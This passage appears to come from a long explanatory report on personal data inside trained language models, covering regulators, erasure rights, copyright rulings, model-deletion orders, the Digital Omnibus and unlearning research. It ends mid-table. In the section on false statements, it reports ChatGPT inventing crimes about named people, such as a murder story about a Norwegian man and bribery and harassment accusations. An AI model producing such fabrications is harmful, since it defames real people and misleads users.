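The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model if its developer had no legal basis for the training. According to the EDPB, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if that is proportionate. It may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

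If the developer later runs a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes that use unlawful too. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must take the breach into account when balancing its interests against those of the people concerned.

According to the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), a developer's breach of data protection law does not affect a different company that runs the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), however, expects that company to have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people whose data was used.

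However, if the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation. The unlawful training doesn't make that operation unlawful, although an authority can still punish the developer for it. This is reasonable if the harm lies in disclosure, but it means a developer could train on Ilse's post unlawfully, ensure that nobody can get anything about her out of the model, and still benefit from having used the post.

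Ilse's post also concerns her health, and the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The EDPB leaves this out of its analysis but cites a CJEU ruling that creates a problem for web scrapers. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the prohibition covers the whole set. One exception covers data that a person has manifestly made public, and the CJEU asks whether the person clearly intended the general public to see it. Ilse used her own name, but she may have been writing for other people with epilepsy.

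### France, California and a middle view

CNIL also decides case by case. It tells developers to try extraction attacks on their own models and document the analysis. It accepts that robust filters around a model can sometimes keep a company's use of the model outside the GDPR.

A commentary by the law firm VISCHER (2024) argues that a model contains only the few personal data that it memorised because they occurred often in training. Retrieving these data requires a suitable prompt, so the legal question is whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter one in a given application. A company that translates manuals with a model has no reason to type in Ilse's name, while an insurer that uses the same model to look up applicants might do so every day. This test fits the CJEU's focus on realistic means of identification. The assumption about frequency is too simple, though, because in later experiments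 repetition was a poor guide to which personal details leaked.

California's legislature settled the matter by statute. AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind the bill, had read the Hamburg paper with dismay and found it "fascinating that anyone would contend that private data is not being stored", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

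This wording avoids the argument about tokens because it depends on what a system can output, not on how it stores information. But the statute sets no threshold for "capable", and a language model can be made to output almost any string. Nor does the statute distinguish a memorised fact from a correct guess. Even a Californian in Ilse's position might gain little from it. The act's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person who asks, and its definition of personal information excludes much that people have lawfully made public. A post scraped from an open forum could be excluded on both grounds.

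### Songs and photographs in the weights

Copyright judges have had to examine the same technical facts, because a rightholder may claim that a model contains a copy of a work. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich regional court held in November 2025 that a model contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA is the collecting society that manages songwriters' rights in Germany. According to Wyczik's summary of the ruling in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, it is enough that someone could reconstruct the lyrics from the model's parameters, even if the model holds no physical copy. Wyczik thinks this stretches the idea of reproduction far beyond its purpose.

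The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*. Conventus Law reports that the case concerned a music generator and six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had entered the lyrics, a style and the title, and the system produced recognisable versions of the tunes. The prompts did not describe the melodies, and many melodies fit the same words, so the court concluded that the music could only have come from the model.

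Suno's main defence was that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim covered only six songs, and that models tend to retain works that occur often in training. The court was right, because a limit on how much the weights can hold in total doesn't show that they hold none of these songs, and the same reasoning applies to personal data.

Suno also argued that a copy needs a stable storage state that can be addressed and read out again. The court rejected this, comparing the model to a JPEG image, in which the information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which discards detail that listeners don't notice. Such comparisons have limits, because an MP3 encoder works on one song and keeps most of it, whereas training mixes millions of works and keeps very little of a typical one. Lemley and Cooper warn that metaphors of storage and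 compression can mislead as well as explain. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) is about the metaphors used in these disputes.

GEMA sometimes had to repeat the same prompt many times, in one case 176, before a match appeared. The court didn't regard this as steering the model, because neither the prompt nor the probabilities changed between attempts. It accepted one matching output per song as proof.

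EU law allows people with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns. The Munich court held that this exception can cover copies made to assemble a training corpus but not the model's memorisation of works. It added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Neither Munich judgment was final when delivered, and Conventus Law expects Suno to appeal.

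The High Court in London reached the opposite result in November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy that the company had brought into the United Kingdom. Stability AI argued that the model's weights contain none of the photographs and cannot reproduce them (Carpmaels & Ransford, *Getty v Stability AI*). The court rejected Getty's claim. Herzog (2025) contrasts this with the Munich court's finding of "fixation".

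The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, not because the weights stored its pictures. The judge held that an object which has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. She didn't have to decide whether Stable Diffusion had memorised a particular photograph, whereas the Munich court had to decide whether each song had been memorised. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

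According to Lemley and Cooper, American courts have not yet faced the question of whether a model contains a copy of a work. The US Copyright Office has taken the position that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, but it cited no case in support. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to be more practical and to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. If a court did find a copy, making the model or downloading its weights would infringe copyright unless an exception such as fair use applied, even if nobody ever asked the model for the work. If the model held only information it could use to assemble the work in reply to particular prompts, the output might infringe but the model probably wouldn't.

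They find this result unsatisfying as policy but think it the most likely one under current law. Lemley has represented AI developers, including Meta, in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction does not entirely favour those developers, since on the two scholars' own measurements Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *1984*. Their approach also fits the evidence better than a single rule for all models would, because how much of a text a model memorises varies so much between texts.

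### The advice to the EU's highest court

The CJEU now has its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who gives the judges independent advice, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

The Advocate General advises the Court to declare the questions about training inadmissible because he sees no evidence that Google trained its models on these articles (CJEU press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also notes that the publisher's right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and he doesn't regard training as such a use. For completeness, he adds that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026),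 in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that this exception requires lawful access, so a developer may not take its data from obvious pirate sites.

This general permission is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark about memorisation that developers can't prevent. But it is weak evidence of how the CJEU will treat trained models. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" only in the hypothetical part of its analysis, and Szpunar reserves the right to refine his provisional views on such matters in future cases. His advice doesn't bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow it, they won't rule on training at all.

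Commentators remain divided. Earlier in the case, Szpunar used the analogy of a book that someone copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* objects that training creates an entirely different product, a model that contains no copies "as such".

### How far the copyright cases carry over

The Munich judgments are most useful on the facts, because they treat particular content as present in the weights even though nobody can locate it there. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's argument, since a song lyric also breaks up into tokens that have nothing to do with any song.

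However, copyright and the GDPR protect different things. Copyright covers the way an author expresses something, and Szpunar stresses that the press publishers' right doesn't cover the facts in an article either. The GDPR covers personal information in any wording. A chatbot that answers "She has epilepsy" copies none of Ilse's sentences but still discloses her illness. A court could therefore be right to find that a model contains personal data about her but no copy of her post. Conversely, memorising the tune of "Daddy Cool" gives a model a copy of a work but no information about people like Ilse.

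It is also harder to prove that a model has memorised a short fact than a long melody, because the model can guess a short fact. One match was enough in *GEMA v Suno*, but it wouldn't be enough for a claim about Ilse's seizure without the kind of controls described earlier.

Whether information counts as personal data also depends on who has it and what else they know, whereas a copy of a song is a copy no matter who holds it. Most readers couldn't tell who "A woman from Cork had a seizure at work" describes, but Ilse's colleagues would recognise her.

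Even if the CJEU eventually accepts that a copyright exception allows developers to mine the web for training data, they will still need a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the personal data they find there.

The burden of proof is more favourable to Ilse than to a songwriter. GEMA had to produce matching songs, whereas a developer who says that its model is anonymous has to show that it is. The legal threshold also favours her. If a model would produce Ilse's post about once in 5,000 attempts, an American judge who asks whether extraction is straightforward might well find no copy. An authority that asks whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant could still find personal data, particularly if the weights are public and a script can make 5,000 attempts overnight.

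## How erasure, correction and objection have been enforced

Regulators have made companies delete whole models, stop training on particular data and pay fines. But no authority is known to have ordered a developer to remove one person's data from the weights of a large language model.

### Orders to delete whole models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone furthest. When a company obtains data unlawfully, the FTC can make it destroy both the data and the models built from it, so that the company doesn't keep the benefit. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

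| Company | Announced | Data at issue | What had to go, besides the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Facebook profiles collected through a personality quiz | Algorithms and equations that came even partly from the profiles |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Photos that people stored in an app | Face recognition models developed with the photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Data about children under 13 in a diet app | Algorithms derived from the data |
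| Edmodo | 2023 | Schoolchildren's data collected without proper consent | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Ring | 2023 | Videos from customers' home cameras | Models and algorithms derived from videos the company had unlawfully reviewed |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Images of shoppers' faces | Algorithms developed with the images, including those of third parties |

Little is public about how the companies carried out these orders, and some orders probably changed little. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was already bankrupt. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. By the time of the settlement it had renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a new face recognition model trained without its users' photos. This let the company give users what they were entitled to and stay in the same business.

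A related case dealt more directly with individual deletion requests. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping transcripts of what children had said to its voice assistant, Alexa, after their parents asked for deletion. The resulting court order bars Amazon from creating or improving its products with voice recordings that customers have asked it to delete, which protects those customers from future training on the recordings.

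In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a model that scored customers' ability to pay. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent Alipay data about roughly 40 million people without their consent, and Alipay had used the data to build the model.

Deleting a whole model avoids most of the technical problems described so far, because nobody has to find out which weights encode whose data. But the remedy suits small models built largely from unlawful data. If a regulator ordered a language model deleted because of Ilse's 150-token post, the developer would also lose what the model learned from the rest of its 15 trillion tokens. Most of the FTC's orders were settlements, so judges have hardly tested how far the remedy can go. The FTC decides whether to bring a case, so Ilse couldn't demand such an order herself.

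An authority also needs a way to make the company comply. In 2022 the French authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photos of faces for a search engine, and ordered it to delete its data on people in France. The following year the authority imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

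Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against a large language model. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. To get the ban lifted, OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to correct false information about them on request, or erase it if correction was technically impossible.

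OpenAI introduced an objection form and offered to erase inaccurate information, but said that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being. The Garante, the first regulator to demand correction from a developer of language models, accepted these measures instead and let the service return.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding, among other things, that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign so that people would know how to object, but did not order it to delete or retrain a model. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

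### False statements about named people

The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has brought two complaints that resemble Ilse's request for correction. The first, made to the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date in replies to prompts containing the person's name only by blocking everything about that person.

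The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for answers about people, and the story no longer appeared, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

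It is doubtful that the model ever memorised the murder story, since ChatGPT may have made it up without any training record behind it. But the model is unlikely to have guessed all of the true details. A regulator who wanted to help Holmen would have to treat the false story and the true details separately, and would need controls like those described earlier to establish which details the model had memorised.

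OpenAI has also blocked names. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it reached certain names, including "David Mayer", "Brian Hood" and "Jonathan Turley". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been to prison for bribery. He had in fact reported the crime. Turley, an American law professor, had complained about an invented accusation of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake.

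This kind of block would stop the crash story when people ask for Ilse by name, but not when they ask about "the woman from Cork who had the seizure". It would also hide her professional work and affect every other Ilse Moran. Editing the weights would be more precise, but the methods tested so far often fail when users reword the question. Giving the model search results, as happened in Holmen's case, may be the best correction available to her at present, provided the results are accurate.

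Neither complaint is known to have led an authority to order a change to a model's weights.

### Ireland, X and Meta

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) usually leads cases against them. In August 2024 it went to the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the DPC dropped the case.

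The agreement covered the posts but did not require anyone to delete or retrain any version of Grok already trained on them. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models described in the previous section. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok.

The DPC intervened earlier with Meta, which paused in June 2024 its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the DPC raised concerns. Meta went ahead on 27 May 2025 with changes that included clearer notices, a simpler objection form, measures to remove identifying details and output filters. The DPC asked for a report on how well these changes worked.

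In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission describes its supervision of AI as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and a way to influence products before processing begins. Intervening early makes sense because it is hard to remove data from a trained model. But this supervision depends on companies coming forward, and it does nothing for people whose data is already in a model.

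A German consumer organisation sought an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025. On a preliminary assessment, the court held that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not achieve its aim equally well by less intrusive means. Meta planned to use only public posts, which search engines could already find, and to leave out identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private.

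The court read the GDPR's prohibition on processing health and other sensitive data narrowly. If a company collects such data about third parties without aiming to, the prohibition in effect applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. Someone like Ilse therefore has to find out for herself that a friend has mentioned her epilepsy.

In this case, the effect of an objection depended mainly on when the user made it. Users who objected before 27 May could keep their posts out of the training, while a later objection could only affect training that had not yet happened. Even an early objection by Ilse would not cover a post in which another member quoted her, unless Meta could recognise her in it.

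### What Europe's authorities found when they checked erasure

Erasure does not always work well outside AI either. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests in general, in a coordinated action under the EDPB. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026), 764 controllers responded, from small businesses to multinational companies and public bodies. Nine authorities used formal investigations and 23 gathered facts. The authorities rated compliance as "average".

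Many failures were basic. Seventeen authorities found controllers with missing or incomplete procedures for erasure requests. In the private sector, 85% of organisations regularly reviewed their procedures, compared with only 25% in the public sector. About a fifth of controllers gave their staff no regular refresher training on data protection, so employees might not recognise an erasure request. Some controllers applied the legal exceptions without considering the individual case.

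Two of the seven weaknesses that Reed Smith lists have close counterparts in trained models, though none of the seven is specific to AI and the summary mentions no finding about such models. Half the authorities were concerned that many controllers had no procedure for erasing data from backups, and some controllers could not prevent deleted data from returning when they restored a backup. Similarly, a developer who goes back to an earlier saved model could restore the influence of a deleted post.

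The authorities also found controllers that anonymised data instead of deleting it, often with techniques so weak that someone could still identify people in the data. A developer that calls its model anonymous makes a similar claim about something much harder to inspect. If organisations often fail to anonymise ordinary records, regulators have reason to ask developers for evidence.

Spain has received more than 7,000 complaints about erasure since the GDPR took effect in 2018, and Ireland more than 3,000. In Slovenia, the share of complaints that concern erasure rose from 4% in 2020 to 19% in 2024. Authorities with that many ordinary cases may struggle to find the time and expertise for a dispute about a model's weights. The joint action for 2026 moves on to transparency, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC welcomes publication of EDPB CEF implementation report* (2026). That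 could help indirectly, because people need to know about training before they can object to it.

The EDPB has also addressed data collection, the stage at which a developer can most easily leave someone out, in its Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping. CNIL encourages developers to let people object before their data is scraped, for example through a list of people who do not want to be included. Such a list would have helped Ilse only if she had known in 2019 that she needed it.

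### Whether a developer must retrain

To be certain of removing Ilse's post from an ordinary model, the developer has to retrain it without the post. Lawyers disagree about whether she can insist on this. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argued in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that she can. In the passage that Graßhoff and colleagues quote, *Algorithms that forget* says that only full retraining has a theoretically proven guarantee, so a request for it "has a legal basis in Art. 17".

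The premise is a little too broad, because some other methods also have proofs, but it holds for a large language model trained in the usual way.

CNIL, by contrast, would let a developer refuse a request when retraining would be disproportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the computing, energy, staff and money that retraining would require. On that basis, a developer could refuse the public figure mentioned earlier but not the person whose insurance claim a model reveals. The insurance model's developer knowingly left it non-anonymous because it would have worked less well otherwise. The developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the person had not objected to the training earlier.

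CNIL justifies the weighing by arguing that erasure mostly follows from the right to object, which already involves a balance of interests. This argument works for someone who objects to lawful training, but less well for someone who withdraws consent or whose data the developer used unlawfully, because Article 17 lists these as separate grounds and attaches no balancing test to them.

The article's wording also supports Juliussen and colleagues. It mentions the cost of implementation only in its second paragraph, on informing other controllers about data a company has made public. The first paragraph, on the company's own duty to erase, does not mention cost. But the GDPR's preamble says that data protection is not an absolute right and names the freedom to conduct a business among the rights to be balanced with it. The EU's highest court has not settled the matter.

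By CNIL's criteria, Ilse has a better case than the public figure. She is a private person, the post is about her health, and CNIL gives a false accusation of wrongdoing as an example of serious harm. But retraining the model would cost as much in her case as in any other, so she would probably get a filter instead.

CNIL lets developers collect requests and handle them together when they next retrain. A controller normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests. If retraining takes longer, developers can use filters in the meantime. Developers regularly train new models, and leaving one post out of the next run takes little more work than finding it. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the developer withdraws the old model. CNIL expects developers to give customers the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it.

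CNIL also warns that if unlearning methods improve, a developer may have to grant a request that it could refuse today. Developers therefore have a reason to record the requests they refuse. They also have less incentive to fund unlearning research, because it would increase their obligations.

Graßhoff and colleagues point to legal obstacles to approximate unlearning too. It can make a model worse, and nobody knows how much damage would justify refusing an erasure request. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate accuracy, so their developers may hesitate to alter a working model. Unlearning can also affect some groups more than others, which may conflict with the GDPR's own fairness requirement.

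The developer first has to establish what the model contains about Ilse. CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI test their models with a set of prompts, using details the person supplies. They may ask her for the prompts that led her to believe the model had memorised something. If they can't rule out memorisation, they should tell her so. Graßhoff and colleagues see a difficulty, because under Article 11 of the GDPR controllers don't have to gather extra information just to identify someone. A search for Ilse's data might also bring up other people's.

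CNIL says an organisation need not keep identifying details in its training data solely to let people withdraw consent, if they knew this when they agreed. The organisation might have told them, for instance, that erasure from the model would be impossible. Ilse's cousin could then turn off the training setting to stop future use of the chats, but everything from earlier chats would stay in the model. This is consistent with Article 7(3), which leaves earlier processing lawful. But it could greatly weaken the right to withdraw consent, because a company can limit its later duties by telling people in advance that it won't be able to fulfil them.

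### Models that a request never reaches

A developer that does retrain its model updates only its own copy. Models that other companies derived from the old version, called "models in the dark", can still hold whatever that version encoded about Ilse.

Suppose Ilse complains to a bank because its chatbot mentioned her seizure. The bank bought the chatbot from a software firm, which had adapted a model from a large developer. If the bank fixes its own copy, the firm's other customers still have the uncorrected model. If she complains to the large developer, it may not know that the bank exists. She has no obvious way to find the companies in between. Testing one chatbot with a few questions may also wrongly suggest that it contains nothing about her.

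The law's requirements depend on how the developer distributes the model. If customers can only send it questions over the internet, the developer only has to replace its own copy. If the developer has given the weights to particular companies, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If anyone can download the weights, Article 17(2) requires the developer to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about a request for erasure. Graßhoff and colleagues note that no comparable duty exists for correction, so for a public model the law gives less protection against the crash story than against the post about the seizure.

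Informing the recipients does not update their models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so sending a new version to 1,000 companies transfers about 140 terabytes. Each company then has to repeat its adaptation on the new version, test the result and switch over. Some derived models combine several others, and it is unclear what replacing one of the originals would achieve.

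Enforcement is close to hopeless once a model's weights are public. Meta has reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models. Many of these will be repeat downloads, but nobody has a list of who made them. Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does, but doubt that anyone could enforce its use.

Graßhoff and colleagues add that large-scale updates may sometimes be undesirable, because anyone who received one could recover the deleted data by comparing the old and new versions.

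A similar problem arises within a single company when its models keep learning. Each version is built from the previous one, so a request about one version also affects every later version.

The FTC's order against Rite Aid required the company to tell third parties to delete what they had developed from its images. European authorities could attach similar conditions to their decisions. But a company can only pass on an order to recipients it knows about.

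### The proposed Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon change the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The part on AI Act deadlines is already in force, but the part on personal data is still under negotiation.

The European Commission's proposal would add provisions on AI to the GDPR. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says the proposal clarifies how developers can rely on "legitimate interests" to process personal data for building and running AI systems, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Many developers already rely on this basis, and the Cologne court accepted it for Meta. A new article would make it harder for other courts and authorities to disagree.

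A second provision covers sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a dataset or model despite the developer's efforts to avoid it. Under the Commission's text, a developer that finds such data must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead keep the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

Governments took almost a year to agree on their position. In April 2026, a draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, rejected the article on legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Council was due to agree on a common approach in June, but a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. The text that the Council approved on 21 October 2026 included the article again.

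According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an account by the German trade publication KIberblick, developers would be able to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. The broader right to object would help people whose data a company used on a basis that does not currently allow objections.

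Developers could have sensitive data in their training material only incidentally, and they would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. "Technically impossible" would be a much stricter condition than "disproportionate effort", because a developer that still has its training data can nearly always retrain the model at some cost. If the final law uses the looser wording, suppressing sensitive data instead of deleting it is likely to become normal for large models.

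That would give the developer a legal duty to protect Ilse's health data if it found the data, even if she had not complained. It would also give developers a clear legal reason not to retrain. The evidence on hostile prompts suggests the law would have to set a high standard for filters. Publishing the weights of a model that contains her health data might itself count as making the data available to third parties.

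noyb regards the whole approach as a giveaway. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use almost any personal data they can obtain, including decades-old posts by people who were never their customers, as long as they do so in the context of AI. It considers the added safeguards empty, because the right to object and the duty to organise compliance already apply without them.

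noyb has a point about the safeguards, at least where a company relies on legitimate interest, because people can already object to processing on that basis. Its claim that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail is more doubtful. KIberblick reads the text as leaving the balancing test in place, because the new article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes the test. Much would depend on how authorities applied the test, but a statute that names AI training as a legitimate purpose would probably tip close cases towards the developer.

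Several governments also had doubts. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

Supporters mainly argue that the measures would make Europe more competitive. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's European affairs minister, said they would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted by White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Aura Salla, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. A second argument, for legal certainty, is easier to accept, because developers, regulators and people like Ilse would all benefit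 from knowing in advance whether training on public posts is lawful, whatever the answer is.

The Council rejected a more far-reaching change, the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. However, a new article would treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. A developer that bought forum posts with the usernames replaced might argue that it was not bound by the GDPR, although a post describing a seizure at a workplace in Cork could still identify Ilse.

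Accounts of Germany's role conflict. noyb writes that the Council acted with German support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the position alongside Austria and Estonia. The German government wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, not individual rights, and had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR. noyb's *KI* (2026) adds that the government had also tried to restrict people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies.

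None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and it expects to do so in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Salla's fellow negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, has said that for her there are no compromises on data protection.

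## Evidence that keeping data helps capability and safety oversight

There are better arguments against deletion than its cost, which companies that resist it often cite. Some of what a model memorises is useful, and people who investigate AI systems may need data that others want erased. However, much of what investigators need could be kept in a sealed archive that no deployed model learns from. Ilse's post could be stored there without also being in the weights of a public chatbot.

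### What disappears along with memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed memorised text from the open model OLMo-2 7B and measured what else the model lost. Their method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when a combination of weights moves away from its trained values.

Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own combination of weights. If each combination has a curvature of 100 for its own passage and zero for the others, its average curvature is only 0.1. A combination that every passage depends on, perhaps for grammar, might have a curvature of 1 for each passage and therefore an average of 1. Removing the combinations with low average curvature should then stop the model from reciting the passages but preserve its shared skills.

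Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They needed examples of memorised text only to choose the layers.

Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

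| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the relevant text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

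The edit damaged arithmetic in an oddly specific way. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model set out the same steps as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation depends on narrow mechanisms that the edit also removed.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact, but changed by a few points at most on common kinds, such as a country's largest city. This fits Feldman's theorem that models must memorise some rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

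The experiment is good evidence that developers can't remove everything a finished model has memorised without losing useful abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a single deletion request. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of how the loss depends on the amount removed. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion weights, leaving out one type of source each time. Average performance on question answering fell by 4.8% without Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the data, and rose by 0.4% without social sources, which made up about 1%. A developer that left out Ilse's post would be very unlikely to notice any change.

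Removing memorised data can even improve a model if the data was wrong. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images for an image classifier, which memorised most of them and repeated 81.6% of the false labels. After they edited the model to remove memorised data, it repeated only 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

A developer might avoid much of the loss by keeping rare facts in a searchable store, where it can correct or delete them, and letting the model use a calculator for arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues did not test a full system of this kind, but their edited model could still use facts from its prompt almost as well as before.

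### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

Safety monitoring gives developers another reason to keep data they might prefer to remove, because a model trained on few examples of abuse may be bad at recognising it.

Longpre and colleagues tested this by removing training documents that a classifier rated as toxic. They trained the resulting models further on labelled examples of hate speech and similar material, then measured how well the models identified it. The strictest filter removed 39% of a web dataset. It reduced toxic output by 52% on the researchers' combined measure, but also lowered the model's score for detecting toxicity by 5.2%. A milder filter removed 24% of the data, which reduced toxic output by 35% and the detection score by 1.8%.

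That is a small loss of detection for a large reduction in toxic output. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, detection improved by 1.4% but toxic output rose by 15.6%. Performance on unrelated questions also fell by 2.7% on average under the strict filter, though the researchers say the smaller dataset may explain this.

A developer can avoid making this trade-off within a single model by training a separate detector on the toxic text and keeping that text out of the model the public uses. The detector could memorise personal data too, but it only has to output a score, so a stranger can't ask it about Ilse.

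A separate detector does less to change how the main model writes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that training on some toxic text can make a model easier to steer away from producing it. They trained versions of a billion-weight model on the same clean web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. Then they looked for a direction in the model's internal representations that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifted the representations towards the harmless side as the model wrote.

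This kind of steering can disturb other knowledge if directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap between two directions *v* and *w*, each of length 1, as |*v*·*w*|. If the directions for toxicity and medical language have an overlap of 0.8, a shift of 1 along the toxicity direction also moves the representation by 0.8 along the medical one. In a toy network, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it.

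The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
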